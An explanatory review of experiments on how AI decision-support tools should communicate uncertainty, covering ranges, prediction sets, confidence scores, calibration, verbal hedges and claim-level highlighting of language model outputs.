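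Average accuracy can also hide differences between formats. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (2026) compared decimal numbers with traffic lights in a simulated customer service job. The AI ranked ready-made passages for replying to support emails, and 104 participants decided which to use in ten cases. The two groups reported similar workloads, but their performance differed when the AI made mistakes. Warnings matter most in those cases, which are usually a minority, so a study that averages over all cases could easily miss the difference. The paper concludes that the better format may depend on context and audience.

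How much uncertainty information to show is a separate choice. Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025), in *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, showed 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students AI diagnoses with no uncertainty information, a moderate amount or a high amount. Both the moderate and high amounts improved cognitive load (the mental effort of the task) and mental model calibration (how well a user's picture of the AI matches what it can do). These improvements statistically accounted for the effect on appropriate reliance.

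Jaki and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount of uncertainty information is best, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for showing some uncertainty. Their main evidence against the high amount is that it did not make the AI seem more transparent, but perceived transparency did not account for any of the effect on reliance. The study also randomized the amount of information participants received, not their level of understanding, so the evidence that better understanding improves reliance is correlational.

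### Lower confidence among nurse planners

Most of these participants were doing unfamiliar tasks. The preprint *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of people who plan shifts for a living. The researchers built a tool that forecasts how much nursing care a ward will need and how many staff will be absent over the next 30 days. Twelve ward managers or assistant managers and four registered nurses at one hospital tried it.

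Each person used three versions. The first showed each forecast as a plain line. The second added a shaded band showing the range of uncertainty for each day, with a note explaining that a wider band means a less certain forecast. The third also compared forecasts for part of the previous month with what happened. The first two versions came in random order, and the third always came last.

After each version, participants rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 7. The average was 5.00 with the plain line, 3.94 with the band, and 4.44 with both the band and the past results. Confidence was significantly lower with the band alone than with the plain line (*p* = 0.006 after correction for multiple comparisons). The version with past results did not differ significantly from either of the others.

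Performance did not fall along with confidence. The researchers asked participants to identify the days that needed action, the days with the lowest care demand and the days with the most absences. They scored answers from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning that a participant named every correct day and no wrong ones. For days that needed action, the average score was 0.96 with the plain line and 0.94 with either band. Across all three versions, confidence was not significantly related to performance, though a study of 16 people could have detected only a strong relation.

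This study tested how well participants read the screen, so it can't tell us whether the resulting shift plans were better or worse. The tool also marked the days that needed action, so participants could find them without using the band. It is also unclear whether the lower confidence was justified, because the researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the questions, and the widths do not reflect how often the forecasts were wrong. If planners had been too sure of the plain line, the drop in confidence from 5.00 to 3.94 would be an improvement.

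It is much clearer that people had trouble reading the band itself. When Rollwagen and colleagues asked which days had the least certain forecast of absences, the average score was 0.31 with the band and 0.50 after they added past results. For the most certain forecasts of care demand, the scores were 0.38 and 0.28, respectively. Many people looked for the band's highest or lowest point instead of its widest or narrowest, and kept doing so even after reading the note about width. A band from 9 to 11 nurses shows a more certain forecast than one from 3 to 8, but it is higher on the chart.

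Others understood the band but saw no use for it. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another participant said that high uncertainty about absences would be a reason to plan a staff reserve. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend building such suggestions into the display, with worked examples and a warning in words when uncertainty passes a set level, but they did not test these changes. They also cite an experiment on skin cancer screening by Cao and colleagues, in which people adjusted their reliance more appropriately when uncertainty was shown as a frequency, such as a number of cases out of 100. This is some evidence that format can matter, despite the null result for needles and dotplots.

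### A trial of prediction sets

When the answer is a category, the tool can show a prediction set instead of a range. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 people and three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in an online comment, and classifying a name in a sentence, for example as a person or a place. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal prediction set.

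A conformal set gets longer as the model's uncertainty increases, while the list of three stays the same length. The researchers matched the coverage of the two as closely as they could and told participants how often the lists contained the right answer. Participants could choose an answer outside the list. Everyone practised on 20 examples first and saw the correct answer after every choice.

| Task | Possible answers | Average size of conformal set | *d*, top three over no help | *d*, conformal set over no help | *d*, conformal set over top three |
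|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 1.68 | 0.3 (not significant) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 10 | 2.49 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 10 | 1.82 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Conformal sets improved accuracy over both alternatives in every task, even though they contained the right answer slightly less often than the lists of three (91.8% against 94.4% for emotions). They had no consistent effect on speed. People with conformal sets were clearly faster at classifying names, but not at the other two tasks.

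Cresswell and colleagues attribute the improvement to two things: conformal sets are shorter on average, and people can judge the model's uncertainty from their length. The trial cannot separate these explanations. Short sets also help by revealing the model's top answer. The researchers did not show which listed answer the model ranked highest, so people given three answers could not identify it, while people given a conformal set could whenever the set had only one member. Conformal sets gave the largest advantage in these single-member cases. When the researchers replaced the object model with a weaker one, fewer sets had a single member and the advantage shrank.

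The trial does not show that sets are better than a single answer with a calibrated probability, because no group saw that display. On two of the three tasks, the model's first choice alone was more accurate than people with any kind of help. On the emotion task, for example, the model's accuracy was 67.2%, against 59.1% for people with conformal sets. On the object task, people did better than the model even without help, and the combination sometimes did better than either alone. But for objects that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries, people with sets tended to do worse than people on their own.

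Participants chose an answer from the conformal set about as often as the set was supposed to contain the right one. For objects, they did so 95% of the time against a stated coverage of 94%, and for emotions both figures were 92%. They followed the lists of three slightly more often than the stated coverage. The match is encouraging, but an agreement rate doesn't show whether people rejected the sets that left out the right answer.

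Set size was a useful sign of difficulty. People who worked without help, and never saw a set, were less accurate on cases where the model produced larger sets. A tool could therefore use set size to direct attention, for instance by allowing more time for cases with four or five possible answers. However, the stated coverage may not hold for those cases, because it is guaranteed only on average across all cases.

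### Whether there is a right way to use a set

A prediction set with one member is easy to act on, but when it has two or more, the person has to choose between them without probabilities. Hullman and colleagues argue that this leaves the best use of a prediction set underdefined. Decision theory gives a rule for acting on a calibrated probability, such as booking when it is above 20%, but several rules are reasonable for a set, and they can lead to different actions.

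Suppose half of the patients with certain symptoms have condition A, a third have B and a sixth have C, and a tool shows the set "B or C". Treating for B leads to a loss of 3 units if the patient has C, and treating for C leads to a loss of 2 units if the patient has B. The correct treatment leads to no loss. A further test would show which condition the patient has, at a loss of 1.2 units. The frequencies come from an example by Hullman and colleagues, but the losses are invented. The table gives the loss for each action, assuming that the set contains the right answer.

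| Rule for reading the set | Treat for B | Treat for C | Test first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is twice as likely as C, because it is twice as common | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.20 | Treat for B |
| B and C are equally likely | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.20 | Treat for C |
| Assume the worst | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.20 | Test first |

Three doctors who see the same set and agree on how bad each outcome would be can therefore do three different things. All three could also be missing useful information, because the model may have given C a much higher probability than B for this patient and the set would not show it. If the doctors knew how often past patients with the set "B or C" had turned out to have each condition, they could weigh the two properly. However, 20 possible conditions make over a million possible sets, and few patients would share any one of them.

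The person's own knowledge makes the problem harder. Prediction sets are meant for people who partly understand how a patient's characteristics relate to the diagnosis, and whose knowledge differs in part from the model's. Someone who understood that relationship fully would learn nothing from the set, and someone who knew nothing about it would have little reason to be in charge of the decision. A doctor who has noticed something that isn't in the record can't assume the stated 90% holds for that patient, and the set doesn't show how strong the clue has to be before the doctor should choose a condition outside it.

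People use prediction sets in several ways. Hullman and colleagues describe studies in which some participants formed their own answer and then checked whether it was in the set, while others read the set first and considered only its members. Doctors interviewed by Lu and colleagues said they would check that a set did not contain a condition that made a treatment dangerous, and would look for serious conditions that meant a patient should stay in hospital.

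Neither of those uses requires choosing a single diagnosis, so the missing probabilities matter less. But both uses depend on reliable coverage for each condition, which ordinary conformal sets do not guarantee. Sets with 90% coverage overall could still leave out a rare condition for every patient who has it, so a hospital that wants doctors to use the sets to rule out a condition should check coverage among patients who have that condition.

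There is still a good case for prediction sets. Their coverage guarantee holds for any model, as long as new cases resemble the held-out ones. Calibrated probabilities for every possible answer are much harder to obtain, because the amount of data they require grows exponentially with the number of answers. A tool that chooses among hundreds of diagnoses may therefore be able to offer a valid set but not reliable probabilities. A set also narrows the options to a number a person can consider, such as four labels instead of a thousand.

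Cautious users can resolve the ambiguity with the worst-case rule in the table. Hullman and colleagues report a 2025 proof by Kiyani and colleagues that this rule is optimal for someone who knows only the set and its coverage and wants the lowest limit on losses that will hold at the stated frequency. The rule may suit some medical decisions, but it would be too cautious where a severe, very unlikely condition keeps appearing in sets and leads to a test every time.

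People in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues made better choices with sets even though nobody gave them a rule, which is the strongest practical reply to the objection. Hullman and colleagues do not treat the missing rule as a reason to avoid sets, since people may not use probabilities as decision theory recommends either. Their objection still limits what a designer can conclude from the trial, because the participants had no specialist knowledge and all wrong answers counted equally. The trial did not test the problem in the table, which a doctor faces when she has information that the model was not given and some errors are much worse than others. Straitouri and Rodriguez let people choose only from the set, which raised accuracy in an image-labelling task. The same restriction would stop a doctor from acting on a clue that was missing from the model's input.

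### Does admitting uncertainty destroy trust?

Experiments on information sources in general, rather than AI tools, provide the broadest evidence on whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis in *Royal Society Open Science*, combined 28 experiments that compared messages with and without uncertainty. It found no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the 28 studies found no effect individually. The result was the same in the seven studies without major methodological problems. Most of the experiments used invented communicators, so they can't show how trust develops when people deal with the same source for months, as a doctor does with a risk calculator.

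An average effect of zero could also result from opposite reactions cancelling out. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, found that the effect of communicating uncertainty on trust depends on whether the evidence agrees with what people already believe. Doctors may likewise react differently to a wide range depending on whether the prediction confirms or contradicts their diagnosis, though studies of the general public are not enough to show this.

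When a survey experiment with 10,519 people added a range to COVID-19 statistics, people may have found the number slightly less trustworthy, but their view of the source did not change (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*). *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* combined four experiments and found that a range slightly reduced trust in the number (*d* = −0.15). A statement in words that the number was uncertain made people perceive about twice as much uncertainty as a range did (*d* = 0.88 against 0.43). This favours a range over a vague caution such as "this estimate may be inaccurate", which doesn't tell the reader how inaccurate the estimate might be.

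The findings for medical tools are similar. According to *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information*, studies of prognostic tools that show a range such as "20%–30%", or explain why a number may not apply to a particular patient, have often found no effect on trust or credibility. Trust in the system also changed little in the nurse-scheduling study, averaging 4.97 with the plain line and 4.80 with the band, a difference well within chance. However, the planners' confidence in their own decisions fell by a full point.

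A wide range should somewhat reduce trust in an individual number. A planner who relies less on a forecast of 8 days after seeing "2.8 to 13.2 days" is reading the screen correctly. It would be harmful if planners distrusted forecasts with narrow ranges just as much, but an average trust rating would not show this.

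## When a confidence score helps and when it misleads

The simplest way to show uncertainty is a single confidence score beside the recommendation, such as "long stay, 70% confident". To use it, a nurse has to compare the 70% with her own chance of being right about this patient. Suppose that chance is 60% and that her mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. The tool is right and she is wrong in 28% of cases (0.7 × 0.4), while she is right and the tool is wrong in 18% (0.3 × 0.6). When they disagree, the tool is therefore right 61% of the time (28/46), so she should follow it. If her own chance were 80%, she should override the tool when they disagree.

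This comparison identifies the answer that is more likely to be right, but acting on that answer is not always best. In the earlier ward example, if the tool is 74% confident in a short stay, there is still a 26% chance of a long one, which is enough to justify a booking.

### Scores that match the answers and scores that don't

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested what people do when the score is misleading. They asked 184 adults to solve 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered alone, then saw an answer they believed came from an AI system, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The researchers scripted the advice to be right for 10 of the 20 puzzles, which was still more accurate than people in a pilot study, who solved only about 26% without help.

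For eight puzzles, the label correctly showed high confidence when the advice was right and low confidence when it was wrong. For seven, the researchers reversed the labels. The other five had medium-confidence labels. Nobody told the participants that some labels were misleading.

| Measure | Label matched | Label reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after seeing the advice | 20 points (95% interval 18 to 23) | 2 points (0 to 4) |
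| Appropriate reliance | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |
| Rated usefulness of the advice (1 to 4) | 2.21 | 2.09 |

Automation bias measures overreliance with an odds ratio that compares how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice with how often they kept it. Conservatism bias measures underreliance by comparing how often people kept a wrong answer despite right advice with how often they switched. For both measures, a value above 1 means the mistake was more common than the correct response. The appropriate reliance score is the share of cases in which people used the advice well, including cases where they became more confident when their answer and the advice were both right, or less confident when both were wrong.

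Reversing the confidence labels, so that wrong advice was shown with high confidence and right advice with low confidence, made people more likely to accept wrong advice and to reject right advice. Rejecting right advice, or underreliance, was the larger problem. People whose first answer was wrong usually kept it when the right advice was labeled low confidence, while confident wrong advice failed more often than not to change an answer that was already right.

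The figures also suggest that people simply leaned towards advice marked high and away from advice marked low, so whether the labels helped depended on which advice the researchers had attached them to. Automation bias was 0.46 for both reversed labels and high confidence, because wrong advice with a high label belongs to both groups. Conservatism bias was 6.29 for reversed labels and 5.96 for low confidence.

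Part of the gap between 20 and 2 points could come from the puzzles, since the matched and reversed labels appeared on different puzzles, in the same order for everyone. The experiment also had no group that saw advice without a label, so we can't tell from it whether a confidence score is better than none.

### Calibration is not the same as telling right from wrong

Fregosi and colleagues call the matched labels "calibrated", but the labels separate right answers from wrong ones much better than calibration requires. If a score of 70% is calibrated, 30% of the answers that receive it are wrong. In this experiment's matched group, every answer with a high label was right and every answer with a low label was wrong.

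In an invented example, four tools each answer the same 100 questions and get 50 right, but they attach different scores to their answers. The user has a 40% chance of being right on any question, whether or not the tool is right, and follows the tool whenever its score is above 40%.

| Tool | Scores on its 50 right answers | Scores on its 50 wrong answers | Calibrated? | AUROC | User's final right answers |
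|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% on all | 50% on all | Yes | 0.50 | 50 |
| B | 70% on 35, 30% on 15 | 70% on 15, 30% on 35 | Yes | 0.70 | 55 |
| C | 100% on all | 0% on all | Yes | 1.00 | 70 |
| D | 60% on all | 55% on all | No | 1.00 | 50 |

AUROC measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means the score does not separate them, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

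Tool A's score is calibrated but the same for every case, like the earlier tool that gave every patient a 31% chance. The user follows all 100 answers and gets 50 right. With tool B, she follows the 50 answers scored at 70%, and 35 of them are right. She relies on her own judgment for the rest and gets 20 right, for a total of 55. Tool C lets her accept every right answer and reject every wrong one.

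Tool D separates right answers from wrong ones as well as tool C does, but the user can't tell because both of its scores are above 40%. A developer can fix this by recalibrating the scores on past cases, which changes 60% to 100% and 55% to 0%. Recalibration doesn't help tool A, whose right and wrong answers have the same score, because it changes the score for a whole group of answers and can't split the group.

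The matched labels in the puzzle experiment correspond to tool C, and the reversed labels to tool C with its scores swapped. Most real tools are more like tool B. Under the experiment's definition, all 15 of tool B's wrong answers with a score of 70% would count as miscalibrated, even though the score is correct for the group as a whole. The 20-point gain is therefore closer to what people could achieve with an ideal score than to what a developer should expect from calibrating an ordinary score.

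Correcting a model's confidence scores can bring them closer to its actual accuracy without making them better at showing which answers are wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested the language model GPT-4.1 on choosing puzzle pieces from a person's descriptions. The model chose the right piece 53% of the time, but the probabilities it gave its choices averaged 97%. Temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 0.44 to 0.16, and the corrected scores no longer exaggerated the model's accuracy. But the AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate right choices from wrong ones, went from 0.64 to 0.62.

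### Whether people notice a miscalibrated score

Fregosi and colleagues suggest that their participants may have sensed when the labels were misleading, because participants rated advice with matched labels as slightly more useful. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked people directly whether they had noticed, and most had not.

In their first experiment, 126 people decided whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants did ten practice tasks without learning the correct answers, then said whether they thought the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident AI identified the problem, and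 most thought its confidence was about right.

They then did 30 more tasks, again without learning the correct answers:

| Average confidence | Share of advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points |

Overconfident scores increased overreliance on the AI, and underconfident scores increased underreliance. Shifting the scores by 10 points in either direction lowered people's accuracy by about 5 points, even though the AI was equally accurate in all three groups. We would expect this pattern if people compared the scores with their own ability. Working alone, they got about 65% of such photos right, which is above the underconfident average score of 60% and well below the overconfident average of 80%.

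The second experiment, with another 126 people, tested whether telling users about miscalibration helps. Before the practice tasks, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Participants also learned the correct answer after each practice task and the AI's overall accuracy at the end. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem (76% for underconfidence and 74% for overconfidence).

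Participants' decisions did not improve with the warning. With the overconfident AI, the researchers' measure of overreliance fell from 41% to 32%, but their measure of underreliance rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy rose by 8.0 points, not significantly different from the 7.2-point gain without the warning. With the underconfident AI, none of these measures changed significantly. Participants also lost trust in the AI's answers, although only its confidence was wrong and its accuracy was still 70%.

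The warning's wording may have made this worse. Its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, a 20-point gap, when the actual gap was 10 points. Even with an exact warning, users would have to correct every score in their heads. A developer who knows the scores are 10 points too high can correct them before anyone sees them. Li and colleagues also consider better calibration the real solution.

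In this study, "calibrated" means only that the AI's average score equals its overall accuracy, which is a weaker meaning than in the puzzle experiment. An AI that was right 60% of the time at a score of 80% and 80% of the time at a score of 60% could still meet this definition. The results show that an average that is too high or too low does harm, but not how much people gain when each score matches the frequency of right answers.

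There is also evidence that a calibrated score isn't always the best to show. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, in which making an AI seem more confident than it was sometimes improved people's accuracy. This could happen if people give good advice too little weight, since a higher score would offset their caution. But users who take the score literally would rely on the AI too much, and an exaggerated score is hard to defend in a hospital where doctors are responsible for the outcome.

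### When people and the model find the same cases hard

An accurate confidence score can change whose answer people follow without improving their decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found this in an experiment where 72 people recruited online used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Half of them saw the model's confidence as a frequency, such as "correct 8 times out of 10" on similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures closely matched the model's accuracy.

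People who saw the scores followed the model more often when its confidence was above 80%, while people who didn't see them followed it at roughly the same rate at every level of confidence. The scores therefore had the intended effect on reliance, but the accuracy of final decisions did not differ significantly between the groups. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small improvement.

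Zhang and colleagues explain the result by comparing where people and the model made mistakes. People working alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. When the model was confident, people usually agreed with it already, so showing the score could change few decisions. When the model was unsure, people were unsure too, and their answers were no better than the model's on average.

Another invented example shows why this matters. A tool is right for 90% of easy patients and 60% of hard ones, its scores are perfectly calibrated, and there are equal numbers of each. Two nurses are both right 70% of the time overall:

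| | Patients the tool finds easy | Patients the tool finds hard | Best combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 90% | 60% | |
| Nurse 1 | 85% | 55% | 75% (always follow the tool) |
| Nurse 2 | 55% | 85% | 87.5% (follow the tool only when it is confident) |

The first nurse does best by following the tool every time, whatever its score. The second gains 12.5 points over the tool alone because she can use the score to decide when to rely on her own judgment. This difference comes entirely from which patients each nurse gets right, so a developer can't predict the benefit of a score from the tool's calibration and the users' average accuracy.

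Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage over the model by removing marital status from its inputs and telling these participants that they had information the model lacked. This made no significant difference either, perhaps because marital status added so little to the model's accuracy. On a standard test set, the model was right 83% of the time without it and 84% with it. A doctor who has examined the patient may know something far more useful.

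*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes another experiment, which illustrates how much the task can matter. The researchers used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% and people with the AI 90%. People knew enough about birds to correct many of the AI's mistakes while accepting its help with their own.

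### What a comparison between studies can show

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The researchers tested which features of the experiments might explain why results varied, and found no significant effect of whether the AI showed its confidence. They suggest that researchers may want to give confidence displays less attention and study other factors, such as how people and AI divide the work.

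That advice goes further than the evidence. The analysis compared experiments that showed confidence with others that did not, and these could differ in many other ways, including whether the AI or the people were better at the task. People working with AI did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (an effect of −0.54), but better than either alone when people were stronger (0.46). If researchers showed confidence mostly in experiments with a stronger AI, the scores could look useless even if they had helped in each experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature separately and say that they had too few studies to detect how features interact.

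The comparison also groups together all experiments that showed confidence scores, whether those scores separated right from wrong answers perfectly or not at all. The result is good evidence that adding a score does not reliably improve decisions across the tasks researchers have studied. It is still consistent with a particular score helping in one experiment, because an average near zero could combine scores that help with scores that do harm.

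A reanalysis of the same studies, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), found that only 10 of the 74 papers included experiments that told participants the correct answer after each case. Without that feedback, users have little chance to learn how far to trust a score of 80%. Combined human-AI performance tended to be better in experiments that gave it, but the estimated difference was uncertain (0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.69).

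This comparison is also between studies, because none of the 74 varied feedback experimentally. In the second experiment by Li and colleagues, combining a warning with feedback on ten practice tasks did not improve decisions with a miscalibrated AI. Ten cases are very few for learning how often an 80% score is right, so longer experience might still help.

Results from such comparisons can also change as studies accumulate. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of explanations, but *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to collect 420 newer papers on generative AI, found that people gained more from AI that explained its answers. It describes these comparisons as exploratory and calls for controlled experiments to test what causes the differences. For confidence scores, such an experiment would randomly assign people to see or not see a score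 of known quality, while keeping the task and advice the same.

### Confidence in words

Language-model assistants often express doubt in words instead of numbers. A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but..." is easy to understand but harder than a number to compare with one's own chance of being right. Even researchers disagree about what the words mean. Fregosi and colleagues note that one study treated 75% as high confidence and another treated it as medium.

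In 2024, Kim and colleagues compared a language model's confident answers with answers that began with hedges. According to Poelitz and colleagues' summary of the study, people had less confidence in the hedged answers and accepted them less often. Whether that helps depends on which answers the model hedges.

Poelitz and colleagues tested this with 210 people in the UK. Participants read recorded conversations in which a person described a puzzle piece and GPT-4.1 chose one and placed it. For each placement, they decided whether to accept it or to step in, for example by asking the AI to check. The model had chosen the right piece only 36% of the time in these cases. Each participant saw one of five versions:

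| What participants saw | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% | 1 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 35 |
| Message with a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% | 21 |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong placements | 74% | 36% | 37 |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 10 |

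In the fourth version, the researchers used the correct answers to add hedges to about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones. People could then tell right placements from wrong ones about as well as those who saw the board. But no real assistant could place hedges this way, because it wouldn't have the correct answers to check against.

The last version is more realistic. The researchers asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one and added a hedge whenever its probabilities were widely spread. Participants thought the model sounded about as unsure as in the version with perfectly placed hedges, but they were much worse at telling right placements from wrong ones. Of the 42 hedged placements, 29 (69%) were wrong. Since 64% of all placements were wrong, adding hedges at random would have done nearly as well.

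Misplaced hedges seem to have made people less likely to accept correct answers. People accepted the 13 correct placements that carried a hedge 49% of the time, compared with 87% among people who saw the same placements with only a description. This is a rough estimate because there were so few placements. The overall difference between these two versions was not statistically significant, but the disadvantage of misplaced hedges compared with perfectly placed ones was.

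The model's stated uncertainty was a poor guide partly because it hardly changed when Poelitz and colleagues added pieces that looked like the intended one, even though errors rose from 19% to 50%. The model often gave most of the probability to a single wrong lookalike instead of spreading it across the similar pieces. An interface that hedges only when probabilities are widely spread would miss many of these mistakes.

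The plain description reduced acceptance of wrong placements from 78% to 57%, barely changed acceptance of right ones, and required no estimate of uncertainty. The original messages were often vague or just repeated the person's own words. When the message instead described the piece the model had chosen, participants could compare it with the request and spot some of the mistakes.

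## Greying out or highlighting the weak parts of an output

A language model's answer usually makes several claims, and a single confidence score can't show which of them is doubtful. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang et al., 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901." Everything in it is true except the date, since she won the physics prize in 1903. In the paper's example, the whole sentence scores 0.52 on a scale from 0 (certain) to 1 (uncertain). A reader with only that score has to accept or reject the true facts and the wrong date together. Separate scores of 0.08 for "Polish physicist", 0.12 for "the Nobel Prize" and 0.81 for "1901" show that the date is the doubtful part. A hedge at the start of an answer has the same weakness as a single score, because it applies equally to every claim that follows.

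### How each part gets its own score

The cheapest scores come from the probabilities a language model uses to write. The model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability based on the text so far. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, turn these probabilities into a displayed value for each word:

displayed uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability of the word's tokens)

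For a word with one token, this is 1 minus the token's probability. The table applies the formula to four words from the Curie sentence, using invented probabilities.

| Word | Token probabilities | Average log probability | Displayed uncertainty | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| was | 0.95 | −0.05 | 5% | Makes no claim alone |
| Polish | 0.30 | −1.20 | 70% | Yes |
| physicist | 0.36 and 0.99 | −0.52 | 40% | Yes |
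| 1901 | 0.45 | −0.80 | 55% | No |

The false date gets 55%, but the true word "Polish" gets only 70%, because the sentence could easily have continued with many other words, such as "French" or "pioneering". A word's probability measures how predictable the wording is, so a rare word can have a low probability even when it is true.

False words can also be probable. Each word's probability depends on the text before it, so an early mistake can make its own repetition likely. One of the wrong answers in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment begins with the false claim that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved spironolactone for acne, then discusses what "this approval" reflects. Given the first sentence, the later words are probable.

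The averaging adds a smaller distortion. The chance that the model writes both pieces of "physicist" is 0.36 × 0.99, or about 0.36, which would give an uncertainty of 64% instead of 40%. The colour of a word therefore depends partly on how the model splits it.

A developer can instead ask the model to list its claims and give each one a score. Scores for whole statements are easier to interpret than scores for words, but the model generates these scores as text, just as it generates the claims. When Zhang and colleagues asked the language model Qwen3-14B whether its claims were true, it output "True" for 93.8% of them, so the answers hardly distinguished one claim from another.

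Repeated answers show whether a claim is stable. Zhang and colleagues had the model answer each question once with its most probable wording, then 20 more times with random variation. Another language model split the first answer into claims and judged whether each of the 20 other answers supported a claim, contradicted it or did not mention it. The claim's uncertainty is

*u* = contradictions / (contradictions + supports)

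Suppose 12 of the 20 answers give a different year for Curie's prize, 3 also give 1901, and 5 give no year. The score for "1901" is then 12/15, or 0.80. The five answers that give no year don't count, because leaving out a fact doesn't contradict it.

This method needs 20 extra answers and a judgment on every claim in each of them. Zhang and colleagues' SpanUQ estimates the same score from a single answer. It is a probe, a small model that reads activations from three of the language model's middle layers. It finds the stretches of text that make a claim and predicts how often repeated answers would contradict each one. This adds less than 3% to the time an answer takes, but the developer needs access to the model's internals and has to train a separate probe for each model.

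Finding the claims is a large part of the work because one sentence often contains several. SpanUQ found 97% of the claims, while splitting the text into sentences found 48%.

Five annotators checked 2,000 of Qwen3-14B's claims against outside sources to see how the scores relate to truth, and judged 18.6% of the claims wrong. The table, calculated from the published results, shows what would happen if an interface marked the most uncertain claims.

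| Scoring method | Claims marked, per 100 | Wrong claims among those marked | Wrong claims left unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers, compared claim by claim | 15 | 11.3 | 7.3 |
| SpanUQ | 20 | 10.2 | 8.4 |
| Word probabilities, combined over each claim | 20 | 6.4 | 12.2 |
| Repeated answers, one score per response | 20 | 5.7 | 12.9 |
| Self-reported confidence, one score per response | 20 | 5.5 | 13.1 |
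| Random marking | 20 | 3.7 | 14.9 |

Comparing repeated answers claim by claim worked best, and SpanUQ came fairly close with a fraction of the computation. About half of the claims marked by SpanUQ would be wrong, compared with about a third for word probabilities. The last two methods before random marking were at a disadvantage because Zhang and colleagues gave every claim in a response the same score. The self-reported row therefore doesn't show how well a model would do if it scored each claim separately.

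SpanUQ's headline AUROC of 0.939 measures how well the probe predicts disagreement between repeated answers, which is what it learned to predict. The annotators' judgments are better evidence because the probe was not trained on them.

### Ways to show the score

Highlighting draws the reader's eye to a weak part, so it suits parts the reader should check. Greying makes a part less noticeable, which helps when the reader should give it less weight, but grey text is also harder to read if the reader still needs to check it.

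Colour intensity can show degrees of uncertainty, but readers have to tell the shades apart. A mark that is either present or absent is easier to see, but it makes all scores on the same side of a cut-off look alike. The same choice arises when a risk tool marks an input that it had to estimate.

The designer can let readers set the cut-off, as Villavicencio and colleagues did in their word-level display. In the Curie example, a cut-off of 50% marks both "Polish" and "1901". Raising it to 60% leaves only "Polish" marked, even though that word is correct and the date is false. This control can reduce clutter, but it can't correct scores that rank the wrong words as most uncertain.

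Zhang and colleagues suggest SpanUQ cut-offs of about 0.3 for medical or legal work, 0.5 for customer-facing assistants and 0.7 for creative writing. These are starting points that they did not test with users.

The most extreme option is to hide weak claims entirely. If an interface hid the 20 most uncertain of every 100 claims in the SpanUQ evaluation, the share of wrong claims in the visible text would fall from 18.6% to 10.5%. But the interface would also hide about 10 true claims, which readers could not check. The visible text would still contain about 8 wrong claims, with no uncertainty marked.

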